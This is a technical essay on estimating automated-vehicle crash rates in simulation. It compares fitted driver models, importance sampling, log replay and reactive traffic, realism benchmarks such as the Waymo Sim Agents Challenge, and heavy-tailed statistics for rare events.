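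$$n\left[\varepsilon\ln 10+(1-\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon/10}\right]\approx 1.4\,n\varepsilon$$

With $n=173{,}692$ and $\varepsilon=7.4\times10^{-7}$, the loss is 0.18. On the same scale, the Bayesian information criterion adds a penalty of 6.0 for each extra parameter, so selecting models by this criterion would normally rule out a one-parameter correction, even one that removed the whole tenfold error.

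A dataset of this size would contain 0.13 crash-causing cut-ins on average, and 88 per cent of such datasets would contain none. In those datasets, the wrong model would score slightly higher than the right one because it assigns more probability to the cut-ins that did occur. Testing on recordings not used in the fit would not help, since ordinary driving dominates those too.

Measures based on plots can make a poor fit look good just as easily. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, fitted a different model to 74,449 cut-ins from a public part of the same programme. They compared the model's quantiles with those of the fifth of the data they had held back. (A quantile is the value below which a given share of the data lies.) The correlation was 0.98 for the gap and 0.919 for the time to collision, which they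 interpreted as a strong match. But quantiles always rise together, so even quite different distributions can score well. For example, a bell curve and an exponential distribution have quite different tails, but their quantiles correlate at 0.90.

### Drivers who choose an action at every step

The cut-in model describes a single instant. In a longer simulation, the driver model must select an acceleration or a lane change for each *background vehicle* (a simulated road user other than the agent under test) at every time step. This model is a *policy* $\phi(a\mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in traffic state $s$.

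The oldest such models are rules. The Intelligent Driver Model, for example, calculates a driver's acceleration from the speed, the gap to the car in front and the closing speed. Sarkar and Czarnecki object that rules of this kind always give the same response to the same situation, whereas human drivers vary. A simple repair is to add a random term:

$$a_t=m(s_t)+\sigma\,\epsilon_t$$

where $m$ is the rule and $\epsilon_t$ is drawn from a standard bell curve. The analyst can fit $\sigma$ to the differences between the rule and recorded accelerations. It describes ordinary variation well if ordinary variation is bell-shaped, but a driver who looks at a phone and does not brake at all may lie far outside it.

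For a choice between separate actions, such as staying in lane or moving over, a common rule gives each action a score $u$ and makes better actions more likely:

$$\phi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\lambda u(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda u(s,a')}}$$

A driver with a large $\lambda$ nearly always takes the best action, and one with $\lambda=0$ chooses at random. If a dangerous lane change scores 1 point below staying put, a driver with $\lambda=10$ makes the change in about 1 of 22,000 decisions. A driver with $\lambda=9$ makes it 2.7 times as often. Sarkar and Czarnecki extend this rule to continuous choices and use it once per cut-in, to choose a speed and a gap. They give higher scores to longer gaps, longer times to collision and faster progress. They let $\lambda$ be negative, so that some drivers prefer short gaps, and mix these types of behaviour in proportions fitted to the data.

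An empirical table avoids choosing a formula. The analyst divides the traffic state into cells and counts how often drivers took each action in each cell:

$$\hat\phi(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}$$

With 20 bins each for speed, gap and closing speed, and 30 possible accelerations, the table has 240,000 entries. Many will be zero because no recorded driver took that action in that situation, and a zero makes the action impossible there in the simulation. The analyst can spread a little probability over the empty entries, but then the rate of rare actions depends on how much is spread, which the data don't determine.

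### What importance sampling needs from a driver model

To reweight a run, the tester has to know how probable each sampled choice was under the nominal model. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, set out the calculation for a policy $\phi(a\mid s)$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability of a crash after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $V(s)$ be its average over the actions that $\phi$ would choose. The ideal proposal is

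$$\psi(a\mid s)=\frac{Q(s,a)\,\phi(a\mid s)}{V(s)}$$

The proposal distribution $\psi$ scales each action's probability under $\phi$ in proportion to how likely the action is to lead to a crash. Each step multiplies the weight by $\phi/\psi=V(s_t)/Q(s_t,a_t)$. If the agent's response is deterministic, $Q(s_t,a_t)$ equals $V(s_{t+1})$ and nearly all the factors cancel. Every crashing run that starts in $s_1$ then has the same weight, $V(s_1)$, which is the crash probability from that state.

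In practice $Q$ is unknown, so Yang and colleagues estimate it with simple stand-ins for the vehicle under test. They warn that if the stand-in is safe in states where the real vehicle crashes, testing will rarely visit those states and may underestimate the crash rate. Combining several stand-ins reduces this risk.

Rules with a random term, scored choices and action tables give the required probability directly. Some models learned from large driving datasets pick the next short movement from a fixed list, as a language model picks a word, and these also give a probability for each entry. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into whole trajectories through many small corrections, can produce varied traffic, but calculating the probability of a particular trajectory takes a lot of computation. A tester can still run such a model and count failures, or reweight its random inputs if the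 software gives access to them.

### Drivers learned by imitation

O'Kelly and colleagues used adversarial imitation to train neural networks to drive like the people in NGSIM, a set of highway traffic videos from the US Department of Transportation. One network drives a simulated car, and a second is trained to distinguish its behaviour from the recordings. The driving network is trained to produce behaviour that the second network classifies as recorded. Because this training happens in simulation, it also covers states that are not in the videos, where simply copying recorded actions works poorly. The driving network receives the car's speed and lane position and the readings of 20 simulated laser beams, and it outputs one bell curve for the throttle and another for the steering.

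One trained network would represent one style of driving, so the researchers trained several and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the 404 weights in the last layer. Each simulation draws a new set of weights from this distribution. Its spread comes from differences between training runs, which need not match the differences between human drivers.

The test placed the agent and five other cars on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. O'Kelly and colleagues call their base distribution "postulated", which is literally true of the starting positions, headings and speeds, since they did not fit these to the videos. They drew each car's speed from a hump-shaped distribution between 10 and 20 metres per second, independently of the cars around it. Real drivers adjust to their neighbours, so independent speeds can produce suddenly closing gaps that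 are rare in real traffic. These choices affected the result, because the search for dangerous runs moved other cars so that they boxed in the agent, and raised the speed of those behind it by 20 per cent.

They tested a controller that relied mainly on laser readings and another that steered by camera images. A run counted as dangerous when the shortest time to collision fell below a threshold:

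| Controller and threshold | Plain simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, 0.14 s | $(1.2\pm0.3)\times10^{-5}$ | $(2.0\pm0.9)\times10^{-5}$ |
| Laser, 0.20 s | $(1.86\pm0.04)\times10^{-3}$ | $(1.6\pm0.1)\times10^{-3}$ |
| Camera, 0.22 s | $(1.1\pm0.5)\times10^{-4}$ | $(0.6\pm0.2)\times10^{-4}$ |
| Camera, 0.25 s | $(6.8\pm1.1)\times10^{-4}$ | $(4.5\pm1.4)\times10^{-4}$ |

The paper's stated aim is to estimate the probability of an accident, but these figures give the probability that the time to collision falls below a threshold. The researchers calculated that time from the centre of the agent's car, so it stays above zero even when the cars touch. Their example videos include a crash with a value of 0.56 seconds, too high to count under any of the four thresholds, and a run with a value of 0.23 seconds without a crash. For the laser controller, raising the threshold by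 0.06 seconds multiplied the probability by 150. The figures are useful for comparing sampling methods, but they aren't crash rates for Interstate 80.

### The OpenPilot test

A year later, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used the same kind of driver model in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* to test OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI that was already in public use. By then more than 4,500 vehicles had it installed, and they had driven over 10 million miles with it.

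Each run lasted at most 10 seconds on a simulated highway with five other cars. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision, measured between the outlines of the cars, fell below 0.1 seconds, so failures included some very close misses. About 1 run in 10,000 failed. At roughly 20 metres per second, 10,000 runs cover the 1,250 miles in the reported rate of one failure per 1,250 miles. The reference estimate used about 160,000 plain simulations, enough to produce about 16 failures, which gives a sampling error of about 25 per cent.

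The assumed weather probably matters more than that. Norden and colleagues chose its distribution by hand, and their formulas imply rain in 42 per cent of runs, always with an intensity of at least 70 in the simulator's units. They draw ground wetness separately, so heavy rain can fall on a nearly dry road. The sun's height is uniformly distributed between the horizon and overhead. Yet rain and direct sunlight were prominent causes of failure, because both impaired the camera's view of lane markings and other cars. A driver in a dry region would encounter the rain failures much less often than the simulated driver did.

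The simulated car also lacked radar, which most vehicles with OpenPilot use alongside the camera, and the researchers acknowledge that radar might have prevented some of the crashes. A fault they traced inside the software depends less on these frequencies. When the sun blinded the camera, the vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software made poor use of that warning and accelerated into the car. Engineers can fix such a fault without knowing how often the sun blinds the camera.

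Norden and colleagues leave building and validating the base distribution as an open problem.

### Assumptions of the fitted models

The models differ in how much their builders fitted to recordings and how much they assumed:

| Model | Fitted to recordings | Chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Speed, gap and time to collision at the lane marking | Constant speed after the cut-in |
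| Sarkar and Czarnecki | Mix of driver types, choice of speed and gap | Formulas that score each choice |
| O'Kelly and colleagues | Driving networks | Starting positions, headings and speeds |
| Norden and colleagues | Driving networks, as above | Starting positions and speeds, weather |

Independence between variables is easy to check in ordinary driving but hard to check among the rare, extreme events that matter most. Zhao and colleagues found from their plots that the gap had very little effect on the time to collision. If the two are independent, one cut-in in a million has both a gap in the shortest 0.1 per cent and a time to collision in the shortest 0.1 per cent. If 1 per cent of those very short gaps came with such a short time to collision, the combination would be ten times as frequent. In 173,692 recordings, the expected number of these events would then be 1.7 instead of 0.2,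 a difference that no scatter plot would reveal. Independent draws can also pair a gap of 60 metres with a time to collision of 1 second, which implies a closing speed of 60 metres per second. The program has to reject such pairs or it will count impossible crashes.

A policy $\phi(a\mid s)$ assumes the *Markov property*, meaning that the next action depends only on the current state. Consider a driver who fails to react in 1 per cent of time steps. If the state contains nothing about attention, ten missed steps in a row have a probability of $10^{-20}$ under the policy. If inattention actually comes in lapses that last 20 steps on average, the probability is $0.01\times0.95^9$, or about 0.6 per cent. Both cases would produce the same single-step frequencies. Adding attention to the state would solve the problem, but videos filmed from outside the cars rarely show where a driver is looking.

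Fitting one distribution to all drivers also ignores the differences between them. In the invented mixture of careful and reckless drivers, this made the estimated crash probability 16 times too low. The imitation-learned models vary from run to run, but in the OpenPilot test one set of weights controlled all five other cars, so a reckless driver never appeared among careful ones. Sarkar and Czarnecki use a mixture that allows for different types of behaviour, but it can learn the proportion of each type only from recorded behaviour. They note that available data often omit rare behaviour.

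Each model describes driving in the place and period of its recordings. The NGSIM videos, for example, date from 2008 or earlier. Norden and colleagues took networks trained to imitate the highway traffic in that dataset and used them on a road that exists only in a simulator.

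## Replaying logged traffic or simulating drivers who react

A tester can avoid fitting a driver model by playing back a recording. In *log replay*, the agent under test replaces the vehicle that made the recording, and all other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the agent does. In a reactive simulation, the other road users are *reactive agents*, which respond to the agent under test.

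### What each method samples

Let $c$ be the opening scene, $a_t$ the agent's movement at step $t$, and $y_t$ the movements of everyone else. On a real road, the others' movements have probability

$$\prod_{t} p^*(y_t\mid c,\;y_{<t},\;a_{<t})$$

where $<t$ stands for everything before step $t$. A reactive simulation replaces $p^*$ with a fitted driver model. Log replay takes $y$ from a recording, so those movements came from

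$$\prod_{t} p^*(y_t\mid c,\;y_{<t},\;a^{\text{log}}_{<t})$$

where $a^{\text{log}}$ is what the recorded vehicle did. Replayed movements are real, but they show what people did around the recorded vehicle. The deployment failure rate depends on what they would do around the agent under test. The two distributions agree only if the agent drives as the recorded vehicle did or if nobody reacts to it.

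Small differences in driving soon produce large differences in position. An agent that brakes 0.5 m/s² harder than the recorded driver is 1 metre behind the recorded position after 2 seconds and 16 metres behind after 8 seconds.

### One scene, simulated both ways

Two cars approach a red light at 15 metres per second, the second 20 metres behind the first. In the recording, the first driver starts braking at 3 m/s² after 3 seconds. The second driver brakes equally hard one second later and stops 5 metres behind the first car.

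Now the agent takes the place of the first car and brakes immediately, at the same rate. The replayed follower continues at 15 metres per second and hits the agent after 3.7 seconds, at a closing speed of 11 metres per second. A reactive follower with the same one-second delay stops 5 metres behind, as in the recording, so the crash under replay is a false failure.

Some real drivers would still crash here. A follower who brakes at 8 m/s² avoids the agent unless they take longer than 2.9 seconds to react. If every follower braked that hard, the failure probability in this scene would be the share of reactions slower than that. A correct estimate needs the tail of the distribution of reaction times. Replay gives a probability of 1, and simulating a follower with a fixed one-second reaction delay gives 0.

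Some benchmarks count only collisions in which the agent is at fault. A rule that always assigns fault to the car behind removes the false failure, but also any real crash that the agent provoked. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* warns that an automated car that brakes harder or earlier than surrounding drivers expect may cause others to run into it.

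In another recording, the first car waits at a side road for a car on the main road to pass. The agent instead pulls out when the other car is 45 metres away and travelling at 15 m/s. The replayed driver neither brakes nor swerves and arrives in 3 seconds. A driver who reacted within 1 second and braked at 6 m/s² would stop with 11 metres to spare, so a crash under replay is weak evidence of what would happen in real traffic. But a simulated driver who always brakes in time would make the manoeuvre look harmless, even though its safety depends on the other driver paying attention.

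Replay can also hide a real failure. Suppose an oncoming driver is waiting to turn across the recorded car's path. The recorded car passes at a steady speed after 4 seconds, and the other driver hesitates and turns at 8 seconds. The agent is more timid, so it slows down for the waiting car, speeds up again when it sees that the car isn't moving, and passes after about 6 seconds. Under replay there is no collision, because the other car doesn't move until 8 seconds. A real driver might take the slowing as an invitation and turn just as the agent accelerates.

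### What reactive agents assume

The simplest reactive agents follow rules such as the Intelligent Driver Model. Montali, Lambert and colleagues write in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) that replayed road users "heavily overestimate the aggressiveness of real actors", while rule-based ones are too accommodating. The rules also leave out much of driving. For example, a car following this model doesn't respond to a neighbour trying to change lanes until the neighbour is in front of it. The nuPlan driving benchmark uses the model for vehicles only. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that its developers chose not to make pedestrians and cyclists reactive because their often uncooperative behaviour is hard to model.

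Driver models learned from recordings can cover lane changes, turns and yielding, but most of their data show people reacting to other people. Drivers may treat an automated car differently, for instance by cutting in more closely once they learn that it always yields. Waymo's dataset includes one of the company's own vehicles in each scene, but it records reactions to how that vehicle drove at the time, and a new version of the software may brake or merge differently.

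Recordings also leave it unclear why a driver reacted. At the red light, the second driver may have braked because the first car did or because of the light. These two explanations predict different behavior from the driver behind when an agent brakes for an obstacle that only its software has detected, on an open road where there is no light to react to.

### A cut-in car that deliberately does not react

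Testers sometimes choose a non-reactive road user on purpose. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* describes a testing framework from the University of Michigan. In its cut-in test, the other car keeps a constant speed once it starts to move sideways and ignores the automated car. The developers chose this to make the test easy to carry out on a physical track. The distance between the cars and their relative speed when the cut-in begins then define each case. The testers grade cases by the minimum braking needed to avoid a crash and leave out the trivial and impossible ones.

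A fixed manoeuvre suits a pass-or-fail test because every vehicle can face the same cases. Some cases are harder than in real traffic, where the other driver might speed up or abandon the lane change. Others are easier, because a real driver might cut in and then brake. The car under test also cannot influence whether the cut-in happens, whereas on a real road it could make one less likely by staying out of the other driver's blind spot.

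The framework therefore estimates crash rates in a separate test with interactive traffic. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator from the same university in which vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists respond to each other and to the car under test. If a tester closes a lane, the simulated traffic slows down and finds other routes, which a replay of traffic recorded with the lane open could not show.

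### The same planners in different traffic

A *planner* is the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) compared planners on 1,090 nuPlan scenes of 15 seconds each. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, comfort and time to collision, but a scene scores zero if the planner causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. The learned traffic came from SMART, a model that builds trajectories from a fixed list of short movements.

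| Planner | Replay | Rule-based traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 93 | 87 | 84 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 85 | 77 | 72 |
| Simple car-following rule | 76 | 77 | 77 |
| Recorded human drive | 94 | 80 | 76 |

The highest scorers stay the same, but PlanTF goes from 9 points ahead of the car-following rule under replay to 5 points behind it in SMART traffic. The recorded human drive loses 18 points because its movements are fixed and no longer fit the surrounding traffic once that traffic departs from the recording.

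Small differences in the table mean little. Hagedorn and colleagues took the replay scores from earlier papers, and *CaRL* (2025), which introduced the top planner, reports lower scores for it than the table does, 91.3 under replay and 90.6 in rule-based traffic.

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, ran a similar comparison with a diffusion model as the learned traffic. Both teams used a set of difficult scenes called Test14-hard:

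| Planner | Rule-based traffic, Peng / Hagedorn | Learned traffic, Peng / Hagedorn |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75 / 76 | 67 / 74 |
| PlanTF | 60 / 59 | 73 / 58 |
| Diffusion Planner | 69 / 68 | 76 / 63 |
| Recorded human drive | 69 / 69 | 86 / 64 |

The two teams' scores agree to within about a point in rule-based traffic, but in learned traffic PlanTF beats PDM-Closed by 6 points in one team's simulation and loses by 16 in the other's. Both papers present their learned traffic as more realistic than the rule-based kind, so knowing that the traffic is reactive isn't enough to tell which planner is better.

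A likely reason is how closely the traffic follows the recording. Peng and colleagues apply their learned model only to the vehicles that interact most with the planner and replay the rest. The recorded human drive scores highly, which suggests that their traffic stays close to the original. Such traffic would favour planners trained to imitate recordings.

Hagedorn and colleagues always select SMART's most probable next movement, so that each run is repeatable. This is useful for ranking planners but unsuitable for estimating a failure rate, because a driver who reacts slowly once in a thousand times will never do so in such a simulation.

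Peng and colleagues also measured how often Diffusion Planner collided with other road users on the difficult scenes. The rate was 1.53 per cent under replay, 2.33 per cent in rule-based traffic and 1.45 per cent in their own simulated traffic. If these are shares of the roughly 280 scenes, the highest and lowest rates differ by only two or three collisions.

### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

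The most widely used measure of realism for comparing traffic models comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which the self-driving company started in 2023. For each scene, entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded movement. They simulate 32 possible versions of the next 8 seconds for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, updating every tenth of a second. The test set contains 44,920 scenes.

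The score measures how probable the recorded future is according to the simulated ones. The original version uses nine measurements, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and departures from the road. For measurement $j$, the organisers fit a histogram $\hat h_j$ to the simulated values and look up the recorded values $z_{j,t}$:

$$m_j=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \hat h_j(z_{j,t})\Big),\qquad \text{score}=\sum_j w_j m_j$$

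The final score is the average over all scenes, with collisions and road departures counting twice as much as the other measurements. Even 32 exact copies of the recorded future score 0.722, because each histogram pools values from the whole 8 seconds and spreads out when a value changes, such as a car's speed.

In 2023, random movement scored 0.155, constant velocity 0.287, and the winning team's best model 0.645. Waymo changes the scoring every year, so results from different versions aren't comparable. On the 2024 version, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for the rule-based simulator SUMO, and Hagedorn and colleagues list SMART at 0.76.

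The 2025 version added a measure of traffic-light violations. On that version, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists SMART-R1, a descendant of SMART, at 0.7855. Its subscores are 0.49 for how road users move, 0.81 for how they interact and 0.92 for how well they keep to the map. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboard is still open.

### Why a high realism score does not imply a correct crash rate

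Crashes are too rare to affect the realism score much, just as they barely affect the likelihood of a fitted cut-in model. Suppose that a road user's true chance of crashing in 8 seconds is one in a million, and a simulator makes it one in 10,000. In a scene without a recorded crash, the collision term is roughly the share of simulated futures without one. With the 2023 weights, where collisions count for 2/11 of the total, this hundredfold error lowers the score by about

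$$\frac{2}{11}\,(10^{-4}-10^{-6})\approx 0.00002$$

which would usually leave a score with four decimal places unchanged. A simulator in which nobody ever crashed would score slightly better than one with the correct rate.

The recorded futures in the test set add up to only about 100 hours, too little to contain many crashes. Tracking errors can also make the recordings show crashes that never happened. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which noise makes the recorded car seem to hit the edge of the road, so a simulated driver who avoids the edge gets a lower score. The paper estimates that this happens in about 6 per cent of scenes.

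A driver model can score higher for realism than another and still crash more often. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART scored 0.755 for realism but crashed more often than drivers trained mainly by practising against copies of themselves, which scored 0.725. The lower crash rate isn't necessarily correct, since a rate can also be too low.

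The challenge is also limited as a test because entrants' software moves the automated vehicle as well as everyone else. The simulator can then coordinate all the movements to avoid a collision, which it can't do when separate software drives the car under test. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of controlling the automated vehicle separately by making it follow a path that differed from the recording, in 2,636 scenes chosen because the new path would force others to react. Replay produced a collision in 83 per cent of these scenes, but because of how they were chosen, the figure doesn't apply to ordinary scenes.

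The table gives the average number of road users per scene that collided with the automated vehicle and were at fault:

| Traffic model | Simulator also moves the automated vehicle | Automated vehicle follows the new path |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | not applicable | 0.98 |
| CTG | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| MTR | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| SMART | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| TrajTok | 0.010 | 0.141 |

TrajTok won the 2025 Waymo challenge, but its collisions rise fourteenfold when it no longer controls the automated vehicle. Part of the rise occurs because Zhang and colleagues chose paths for that vehicle that create conflicts. They also checked that reasonable drivers could avoid those conflicts, so one at-fault collision in every seven scenes is probably far too many. The correct number is unknown because no recording shows how people would have responded to the new paths.

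The best update rate for a traffic model can differ between the two kinds of test. Traffic models generally react better when they update their plans more than once a second, because they use more recent information about what the automated vehicle has done. In Waymo's challenge, however, less frequent updates can raise the realism score, since small errors have fewer chances to accumulate.

Montali and colleagues suggest testing simulators with driving software that the entrants don't control. They note that several entrants designed their methods to avoid collisions, even though real roads have distracted drivers. One entry discarded simulated futures that contained a crash. Montali and colleagues point out that this can remove crashes that the automated vehicle itself caused and make it look safer than it is.

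## What a fitted model says about behaviour rarer than the data

The recordings used to fit a driver model contain almost no crashes. For *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) filmed six stretches of German motorway from a drone for 16.5 hours and tracked 110,000 vehicles over a total of 45,000 km. At the United States average of one police-reported crash per 530,000 miles, about 0.05 crashes would be expected over that distance. The drone flew only in sunny, windless weather, and a typical vehicle stayed in view for 13.6 seconds.

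A simulation built on data with few or no crashes still produces crashes at some rate, and that rate comes mostly from the formula the analyst fitted. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that the root cause of the difficulty in making automated cars safe is that dangerous events are rare in traffic scenes that take very many variables to describe.

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, used highD to measure where fitted formulas become inaccurate. From each model they computed a region that should contain all but a share $\delta$ of a car's possible paths, then counted how many recorded paths left it. They made the test easy by giving the model each car's target lane and using only test situations with close matches in the training data. A bell curve was reasonably accurate for $\delta$ of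 0.01 or more and badly wrong below that. Mixtures of up to four bell curves did no better at small $\delta$. In artificial data with a known distribution, paths left the region about ten times more often than predicted or far less often, depending on the kind of noise.

Cheng and colleagues also tried drawing the region directly from the data, without assuming a formula. The smallest $\delta$ they could estimate accurately was inversely proportional to the amount of data. On that trend, reaching $10^{-8}$ would take trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. They chose a value as small as $10^{-8}$ because a guarantee that fails in one of every 1,000 ten-second periods fails about every three hours.

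This calculation applies if a crash requires one driver to do something extremely rare. A crash can also result from many slightly unusual actions, each of which is common in the recordings.

### Many small deviations or one large one

Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, analyse both possibilities for a sum of $n$ independent inputs, $S_n=X_1+\dots+X_n$. A failure occurs when the sum exceeds a high threshold $\gamma$, much as an aircraft misses the runway when sideways gusts add up. Each input has distribution $F$ and mean $\mu$, and the failure probability is $p(F)=P(S_n>\gamma)$. Data reveal $F$ only up to some level $u$, such as the largest recorded value. The researchers therefore compare $F$ with a version cut off at $u$:

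$$\tilde F_u(x)=\begin{cases}F(x)/F(u) & x\le u\\ 1 & x>u\end{cases}$$

In their light-tailed case, the average of $e^{\theta X}$ is finite for $\theta$ near zero, as it is for the bell curve and the exponential distribution. Let $\gamma=bn$, with $b$ greater than $\mu$. Under mild conditions, there is a positive constant $\theta'$ such that

$$\frac{n}{e^{\theta' u}}\to 0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(\tilde F_u)-p(F)=o(p(F))$$

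The right-hand side means that the error becomes a negligible fraction of $p(F)$ as $n$ grows. A cut-off of $u=c\log n$ is enough, with any positive $c$ for a bell curve and with $c>b$ for an exponential distribution.

In the heavy-tailed case, the tail follows a power law, $P(X>x)=L(x)\,x^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>2$, where $L$ changes very slowly, like a constant or a logarithm. Let $d=\gamma-n\mu$ be the distance from the average sum to the threshold, and let it grow faster than $\sqrt{n\log n}$. Then

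$$u\le\mu+O\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(\tilde F_u)-p(F)=-p(F)\,(1+o(1))$$

The estimate misses practically all of the failure probability. It becomes reliable if $u$ grows faster than $d^\beta$ for some $\beta>1$.

The difference comes from how the failures happen. With light tails, a failure happens when nearly every input is a little higher than usual. With heavy tails, one large input accounts for almost all of the excess while the others stay ordinary, so a cut-off below the size of that input prevents the failure.

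If an agent fails when the sum of 100 independent standard normal disturbances exceeds 50, its failure probability is $2.87\times10^{-7}$. The disturbances in a failing run average only 0.52. Truncating the distribution at 3.72, a level that one disturbance in 10,000 exceeds, lowers the failure probability by about 5 per cent. If each disturbance instead exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-4}$, for $x\ge1$, and the agent fails when the sum is more than 137 above its mean, the failure probability is again about $2.8\times10^{-7}$, but a typical failure contains one disturbance of well over 100. Truncating this distribution at 10, which one disturbance in 10,000 exceeds, lowers the failure probability by more than 99.9 per cent.

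Drivers respond to each other, and their actions depend on what they did a moment earlier, so driving is more complicated than a sum of independent disturbances. For example, a long lapse of attention acts like one large disturbance, even if each moment of it looks ordinary in the recordings.

### How many recordings each kind needs

If $u$ is the largest of $N$ recorded values, the theorems give a rough guide to the amount of data needed. For a power-law tail, $N$ has to be well above $n/p$. For an exponential tail, it has to exceed about

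$$n^{\,1+\sqrt{-2\ln(p)/n}}$$

With $n=100$ and $p=10^{-5}$, these come to 10 million and about 900 recordings. Huang and colleagues say this step from cut-offs to data is intuitive and not fully rigorous.

Their experiments show the same pattern. With ten inputs and a failure probability near $10^{-5}$, 1,000 recordings gave estimates scattered around the true value for three light-tailed distributions. For power-law distributions, the estimates were much too low even with 100,000 recordings, and only with a million were they about as good as the light-tailed estimates from 1,000. The log-normal distribution also led to severe underestimates, although its tail eventually falls faster than any power law. Ruling out a power law therefore does not ensure that a small dataset will give a reliable estimate.

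Analysts often use the *bootstrap* to show how uncertain an estimate is. They draw new datasets of the same size from the recordings, with replacement, repeat the estimate for each one, and report the range that contains 95 per cent of the results. When Huang and colleagues applied this to normally distributed inputs, the range contained the true value more than 90 per cent of the time, even with only 100 recordings. Those ranges were up to 10,000 times as wide as the probability being estimated, which correctly indicated that 100 recordings are too few. For a distribution with a tail like $x^{-4}$, the range missed the true value far too often unless there were 10 million recordings. No resampled dataset can contain a jump larger than the largest one recorded, so the range can be narrow and still far too low.

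Huang and colleagues then fitted the largest values in each resampled dataset with a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard tail formula of extreme value theory. This helped, but more data could make the estimates worse. When they fitted the formula to the top 5 per cent of values, the range contained the true probability in 27 per cent of trials with 100,000 recordings and in none with a million. Because the formula did not quite match the true distribution, more data narrowed the range around a wrong value. When they fitted only the top 0.5 per cent of a million recordings, the range contained the true probability in 97 per cent of trials.

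They recommend testing first whether the data look heavy-tailed. The moment estimator, one of those they tried, classified all their examples correctly with 10,000 to 100,000 recordings, but it could not reliably rank them by how heavy their tails were.

### A power law for driving behaviour

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, propose a formula that covers both ordinary and extreme driving. They train a neural network on 2.4 seconds of a car's movements, and usually those of its neighbours, to predict its acceleration 0.2 seconds later. The network also predicts a standard deviation. Dividing the prediction error by this standard deviation gives a residual $r$, and the proposed law is

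$$P(|r|>s)=\left(1+\frac{s}{a}\right)^{1/k},\qquad a>0,\;k<0$$

For large $s$ the probability falls like $s^{-1/|k|}$, so a larger $|k|$ means a heavier tail. The researchers fitted the law to highD, to drone recordings of a Chinese freeway and two American intersections, and to data from automated cars. The automated-car data came from Waymo, the similar Argoverse 2 collection, and several sets of recordings of cars with driver-assistance systems, mostly adaptive cruise control. The fits explained about 97 per cent of the variation on average.

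Residuals beyond five standard deviations occurred on average about 71,000 times as often as the bell curve predicted, and 0.88 times as often as the power law predicted. Individual power-law ratios ranged from 0.17 to 1.86. Two other common alternatives, the Laplace and Student's t distributions, underestimated the frequency of these events by a factor of about 3.5 to 27, depending on the data.

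The figure of 71,000 exaggerates how wrong the bell curve's shape is. In the Waymo data, where the power law fits best, the fitted curve has a standard deviation of about 2.1. It would be 1 if the network had predicted the spread correctly. A bell curve with the same standard deviation as the fitted curve would put 1.6 per cent of the residuals beyond 5, compared with 3.1 per cent for the power law. The ratio is then about 2, whereas Chen and colleagues report 116,000 for these data. In one set of cruise-control recordings, the fitted curve puts 21 per cent of the residuals beyond 5, but no distribution can have more than 4 per cent of its values more than five standard deviations from its mean.

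The heavy tail matters more at larger values. The Waymo power law gives a 0.47 per cent probability of a value beyond 10, about 3,000 times the probability under the widened bell curve.

Other comparisons in the paper are less favourable to the power law than they seem. The value Chen and colleagues report as the log-likelihood is $-466.459$ for the bell curve in every dataset, because their formula integrates the logarithm of the model's density without using the data. For acceleration along the road, the bell curve fitted the whole observed distribution more closely than the power law did at four of the six highD locations, by one measure of overall difference.

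The shifted power law, when applied to the size of the residual, is the generalized Pareto distribution in different notation. Huang and colleagues got unreliable results when they fitted that formula to the top 5 per cent of their data. Chen and colleagues fitted it to ordinary and extreme residuals together.

### The simulated crash rate

Chen and colleagues also tested the law in simulated traffic. They started each run from a recorded scene. At each step, they drew a new residual for every car, multiplied it by the predicted standard deviation, and added the result to the predicted acceleration. With bell-curve residuals, the cars drove 35.3 million miles on the simulated German motorway without a crash, but with power-law residuals they crashed 3.1 times per million miles. The researchers compared this with a real rate of about 2 per million, from United States statistics. They did not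 use crash data to correct the simulator.

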